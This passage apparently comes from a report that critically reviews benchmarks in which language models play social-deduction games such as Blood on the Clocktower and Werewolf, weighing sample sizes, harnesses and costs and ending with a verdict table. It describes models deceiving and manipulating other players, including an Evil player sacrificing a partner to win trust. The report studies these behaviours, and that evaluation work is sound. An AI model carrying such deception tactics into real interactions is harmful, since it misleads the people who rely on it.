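Most of OpenAI's advantage also seems to come from being hard to deceive. OpenAI's models were more skeptical of isolated evidence when they played Good, according to Blanco (2026) in *El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar*, a Spanish-language report on the tournament. The two companies' models were nearly equal when they played Evil. A reader who saw only the overall rating, or the title of Patel's article, could easily conclude that OpenAI's models were the better liars.

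One of Patel's examples shows the same weakness on Anthropic's side. Astra's Demon claimed to be the Investigator, a Good role that learns who might be Evil. A partner that no longer needed to be alive to help the team suggested that the Demon accuse it. Claude Opus 5.5's Good players executed the partner, and one of them used a power to confirm that it had been Evil. This made the Demon the most trusted player in the game, and Evil won.

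#### The same game with a different result

Clocktower Bench and Clocktower Radio use the same game but rank GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 in opposite order. Blanco reports that Astra was 580 points ahead of GPT-5.4 in Patel's tournament, which puts GPT-5.4 about 150 points behind Opus 4.6. On Clocktower Radio, GPT-5.4 was 64 points ahead of Opus 4.6, with a margin of error of about 88 points.

The two results are 214 points apart, and a difference of more than about 175 points is unlikely to be luck, by a rough calculation that again assumes 40 games per model in Patel's tournament. The harnesses are a more likely cause. Clocktower Radio tested GPT-5.4 with reasoning set to low, requires every player to consider several role assignments, and makes players condense their memories. Either harness could suit one of the models better.

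Running enough games to settle such differences can be expensive. Patel spent about $20,000 on API credits, and Blanco reports that the project's website has 538 games. If those games account for all the spending, each cost about $37. Detecting a 10-point difference between two models' win rates as Evil takes about 390 Evil games per model, which would cost about $29,000 in total at that price.

### Earlier claims about Gemini and GPT models

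In 2024, *Werewolf Arena* compared three Gemini models and three GPT models and described Gemini 1.5 Pro as a stronger player than GPT-4. Only 10 of its 100 games tested this. The rest matched models from the same family or a model against itself.

If two models are equally good, one of them will win at least eight of ten games about 11% of the time. Gemini would have needed at least nine wins for the result to be significant at the 5% level. Bailis and colleagues acknowledged that the number of games limited the statistical significance of their findings.

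"Werewolf Arena" suggests that GPT-4's wordiness made it look suspicious. As Werewolves, GPT-4 players spoke an average of 3.13 times per round, compared with 1.75 for Gemini players. But players bid for turns, so GPT-4 could expose itself by bidding high. Giving every player the same number of turns might have removed much of this difference.

The results for individual roles are even less reliable. When a GPT-4 Seer exposed a Werewolf, the village believed it 66.7% of the time, compared with 54.5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. These percentages are consistent with 8 of 12 and 6 of 11 accusations. The evidence that the game was balanced is also weak. For most models, each side won 40% to 60% of the self-play games, but each model played only five, so that range means a three-to-two split.

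GPT-5 won Foaster's 2025 tournament much more clearly, but another OpenAI model, GPT-OSS-120B, came last. The tournament is good evidence that GPT-5 was the best of the seven models at that version of Werewolf, but no evidence that OpenAI's models were generally better than Google's.

### Verdicts on the reported differences

The table shows three checks for each result. "Fair sides" means the models played each side equally often, or that random assignment over many games made their shares nearly equal. Invalid moves have no column because Game Arena and Clocktower Radio don't publish error rates by model for these games, so invalid moves could still explain part of the differences between models.

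| Reported difference | Fair sides | Enough games | Seen in another benchmark | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro beats the other seven models on Game Arena | Yes | Yes | Not tested | Holds in that harness, but the lead is small |
| GPT-5 mini is weaker than GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast | Yes | Yes | Yes | Holds |
| GPT-5.2 is better than Gemini 3 Flash | Yes | Yes | No, they tie on Game Arena | Holds only on Clocktower Radio |
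| Grok 4.1 Fast is weaker than Gemini 3 Flash | Yes | Yes | No, they tie on Clocktower Radio | Holds only on Game Arena |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro is the best model on Clocktower Radio | Yes | No | Not tested | Not established |
| DeepSeek V3.2 is a weak player | Yes | Yes as Good, no as Evil | Not tested | Holds for the Good side only |
| Claude Opus 4.7 wins less often as the impostor than Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 | Yes | Yes | Not tested | Holds in QUACK, but the cause is unknown |
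| GPT-6 Astra is better than Claude Opus 4.6 | Probably | Yes | Not tested | Holds, but mostly reflects newer against older |
| Claude Opus 4.6 is better than GPT-5.4 | Probably | Unclear | No, the order reverses | Does not hold up |
| GPT-5 is the best of Foaster's seven models | Yes | Yes | Not tested | Holds in that tournament |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro is better than GPT-4 | Yes | No | Not tested | Not established |
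| One leading company's models are better deceivers than another's | Varies | No | No | Not supported |
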